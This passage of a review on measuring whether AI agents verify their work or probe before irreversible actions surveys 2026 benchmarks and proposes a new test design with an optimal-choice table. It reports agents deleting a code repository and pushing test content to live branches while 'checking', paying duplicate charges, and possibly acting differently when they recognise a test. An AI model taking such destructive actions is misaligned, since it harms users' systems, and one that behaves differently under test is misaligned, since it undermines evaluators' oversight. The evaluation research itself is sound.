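| Reminder during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Request to recheck at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times if the harness rejects the first result |
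| Review by a separate model | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

A separate reviewer gave the most reliable gains for its cost. In one task, an agent had tested its own search pattern and called it finished. The reviewer tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent then fixed the pattern. This fits the earlier point about correlated errors, since an agent that rechecks its own work is likely to miss the same things again.

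After one kind of reminder, agents ran a command within two turns at least 90% of the time on Terminal-Bench, but some of those commands tested the wrong thing. One agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked word substitutions that the task didn't allow. Another confirmed that a database query gave the right answer but not that it ran fast enough.

Some checks did damage. One agent, told to verify its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a script that the task needed, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instructions. Another agent pushed test content to live branches and left it there. An evaluation should therefore count any harm that probes cause.

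Agents in Zhang and colleagues' study made few checks while they were still working. After a turn in which they edited a file, they made a recognizable check only 6% to 14% of the time before editing again or finishing. Agents in Luo and colleagues' study almost always checked at the end. The two studies used different software and definitions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that measuring only final checks can miss a low rate of earlier ones.

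When an agent writes code on a disposable computer, a late check is usually good enough because the agent can still repair its work before handing it in. After an irreversible payment, a check can only reveal the loss. Evaluators should therefore report checks made before the commitment separately from those made after it. For actions that can be undone for a limited time, they should also record whether the later check came soon enough to undo the action.

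### The missing test of dry runs and test payments

None of these studies scores whether an agent chooses to do a dry run or make a test payment. No 2026 benchmark appears to do so directly, although one of the many tests for agents that run computer systems might include such a score.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) is probably the closest to a test of probing. It contains 555 customer-service tasks and checks the agent's actions, their order and the final data. In one task, the agent has to validate a transfer before executing it. But the procedure requires this step, so completing it shows only that the agent can follow instructions, and doesn't show whether it can judge when a check is needed.

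The checks on final data are worth copying. In one run, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. It passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 shopping tasks with simulated sellers and real payments in USDC. Some sellers asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought, and agents did so in 52 of 108 cases, although their own purchase records would have shown the mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

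The benchmark detects the wrong payment but gives no separate score for looking at the records or making a small trial purchase. It also counts the whole cost of a failed payment task as waste, not just the money the mistake lost, so a repeat charge of a tenth of a cent can count as much as a far larger mistake.

Other benchmarks cover only part of the problem. Althoubi used planted errors to measure how well a static checker works, but this doesn't show whether an agent would choose to use it. *SIR-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that investigate security incidents, measured tool use. Its agent used every expected tool in every type of investigation, so the score couldn't separate good investigations from bad ones. The paper made that score optional and relied more on whether the agent found something useful.

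### Testing whether an agent knows it needs evidence

In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu and colleagues sketch a benchmark that would test how well an agent chooses a way to gather evidence. It would vary which ways are available while keeping the task, model, prompt length and main actions the same. Some tasks would require a missing fact, some a clearer arrangement of facts the agent already has, and some an experiment.

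The benchmark would score three abilities separately: recognizing that the evidence is inadequate, choosing an action that would improve it, and using the result. It would also test the agent under two conditions. In one, the agent is told explicitly which evidence-gathering action to take. In the other, the same action is available, but the agent isn't told when to use it. If the agent does well only in the first condition, it can carry out a check but doesn't recognize when it needs one.

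Comparing runs with and without a hint matters because a hint can completely hide an agent's failure to check on its own. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes a run in which researchers invited Claude Opus 5 to check an assignment with a verification tool, and it did so in all 144 conversations. This shows that the model will use a tool when somebody suggests it, but doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted.

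Liu and colleagues add that a log of tool calls doesn't show why an agent made them. An agent might open a customer's record to check an address or just to copy a phone number. They suggest recording the pending decision, the evidence before and after the action, and what the agent expected to learn. Asking the agent what it expects to learn during the test could act as a hint, so an evaluator might have to infer this from how the agent's later actions change.

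### A proposed benchmark for probes

The following design is a proposal that extends their idea to irreversible actions. Nobody has tested it.

Each task would have eight versions, made by combining three changes with two options each. For example, an agent might have to free up storage by deleting an old volume. The volume belongs either to staging, as the notes suggest, or to the live system. The host either keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours or erases them immediately, and the documentation for the two cases differs by only one sentence. A lookup either reports which system the volume belongs to or gives only its size and age.

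Company records would show that one cleanup request in ten has named the wrong volume. Suppose that a lookup costs 2 and a question to the user costs 20, while deleting the wrong volume loses 1,000 if the deletion is permanent and 5 if it isn't. The best choices would then be:

| | The lookup names the system | The lookup gives only size and age |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | Look it up, then delete or stop | Ask the user |
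| Recoverable deletion | Delete without looking | Delete without looking |

An agent that probes everything would do badly in three of the four cells. The documentation has to list what the lookup returns, because otherwise an agent could reasonably try an uninformative probe once. The instructions would not mention checking, safety or caution, and the lookup would be one of a dozen ordinary tools.

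When the lookup gives only size and age, the faulty and sound versions look identical to the agent. It should therefore delete the volume without asking the user first equally often in both. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, something in the task is revealing the fault. This test for leaks follows from Zhao and colleagues' proof.

A payment task could work the same way. The agent sends a one-dollar test, the payment software reports success, and the simulated supplier replies an hour later that nothing has arrived. The evaluator would record whether the agent waited for the reply and whether it then held back the full payment. In a dry-run task, the preview would list one file the user needs among hundreds they don't.

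In a second group of runs, the evaluator would tell the agent to make the probe. Suppose an agent prevents 95% of the faulty permanent deletions when told to probe first, but only 40% when not told to. It knows how to use the probe but often fails to see that it needs one. If it prevents only 40% in both cases, its main problem is understanding or acting on the result.

Before testing any model, the evaluator should run simple scripts that never probe, always probe, or probe only when the amount at stake exceeds a fixed threshold. Their scores are easy to calculate in advance, so a wrong score would reveal a bug. If the script that always probes gets nearly the best score, the benchmark needs more low-stakes tasks. The scripts are also useful baselines, since fixed rules did as well as the trained agent in parts of Ding and colleagues' experiments.

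### Would the results hold in real use?

A model may recognize a test from clues such as an invented company name or a database with only twelve customers. This could raise or lower its score. It may probe more than it would in real use if it infers that its caution is being graded, or it may skip the probe if it infers that the data is fake. Skipping would be sensible in that case because nothing is at stake.

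Evaluators can reduce the clues that a task is a test by building it from anonymized copies of real jobs. They can also check the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though an agent may notice the test without mentioning it. A better check is to compare how often the agent probes before the same type of action in the test and in real logs. Evaluators must still keep realistic tests separate from live systems, as the false police tip from Anthropic's test showed.

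Small payments cause a similar problem. Chen, Hsieh and Fu used real payments, but many were for a tenth of a cent. On a separate set of research questions, running Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $2.20 per question, while data cost less than a cent. At such prices, an extra turn to check for a duplicate charge could easily cost more than the charge. By the break-even rule, an agent may be right to ignore the duplicate, even though the benchmark counts that as a failure.

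Larger sums of simulated money would in theory make the check worthwhile, but the agent might not take them seriously. An evaluator can test this by changing only the amount. If the agent probes a $50,000 payment no more often than a $5 one, either it ignores stakes or it doesn't believe the money is real. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could add a version that tells the agent the money is fake. An agent that probes less in that version probably believed the amounts in the others.

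The test environment can also be faulty. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated database that ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that thought it had filtered the records received all of them. Other queries returned an empty list instead of an error. In a test of probes, an agent that sensibly counted records before deleting them would get a false answer and then lose points for acting on it. The researchers threw out 51 runs and wrote 15 automatic checks of the environment. They found the most serious fault only by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent from mistakes.

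Results also vary from one attempt to the next. In Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.5% of tasks over three rounds, but only 78.2% in all three. An evaluator who runs each version only once could therefore mistake chance for a response to the stakes.

Rare losses are the hardest to measure. If an agent causes an irreversible loss in one task in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 ordinary tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reliably distinguishing that agent from one that causes such losses twice as often would take more than 20,000 tasks for each agent.

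Planted faults make rare losses practical to measure. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 200 tasks, each with a planted fault, and the agent goes ahead with the wrong action in 40. If one real task in 200 has such a fault, the agent would cause about one loss per 1,000 real tasks, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.3. Each task should run in a fresh session, because an agent that meets a fault in every other task may start probing everything. The evaluator also has to use the real fault rate, not the test's, to decide which probes were worth making.

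The estimate is accurate only if the planted faults resemble the ones the agent meets in real use. If the evaluator plants wrong account numbers but the agent's real mistakes come from paying on the wrong network, the estimate will be wrong whether the benchmark has 200 tasks or 20,000. Developers should therefore add a new task whenever a real loss or near miss reveals a kind of fault that the benchmark doesn't contain.
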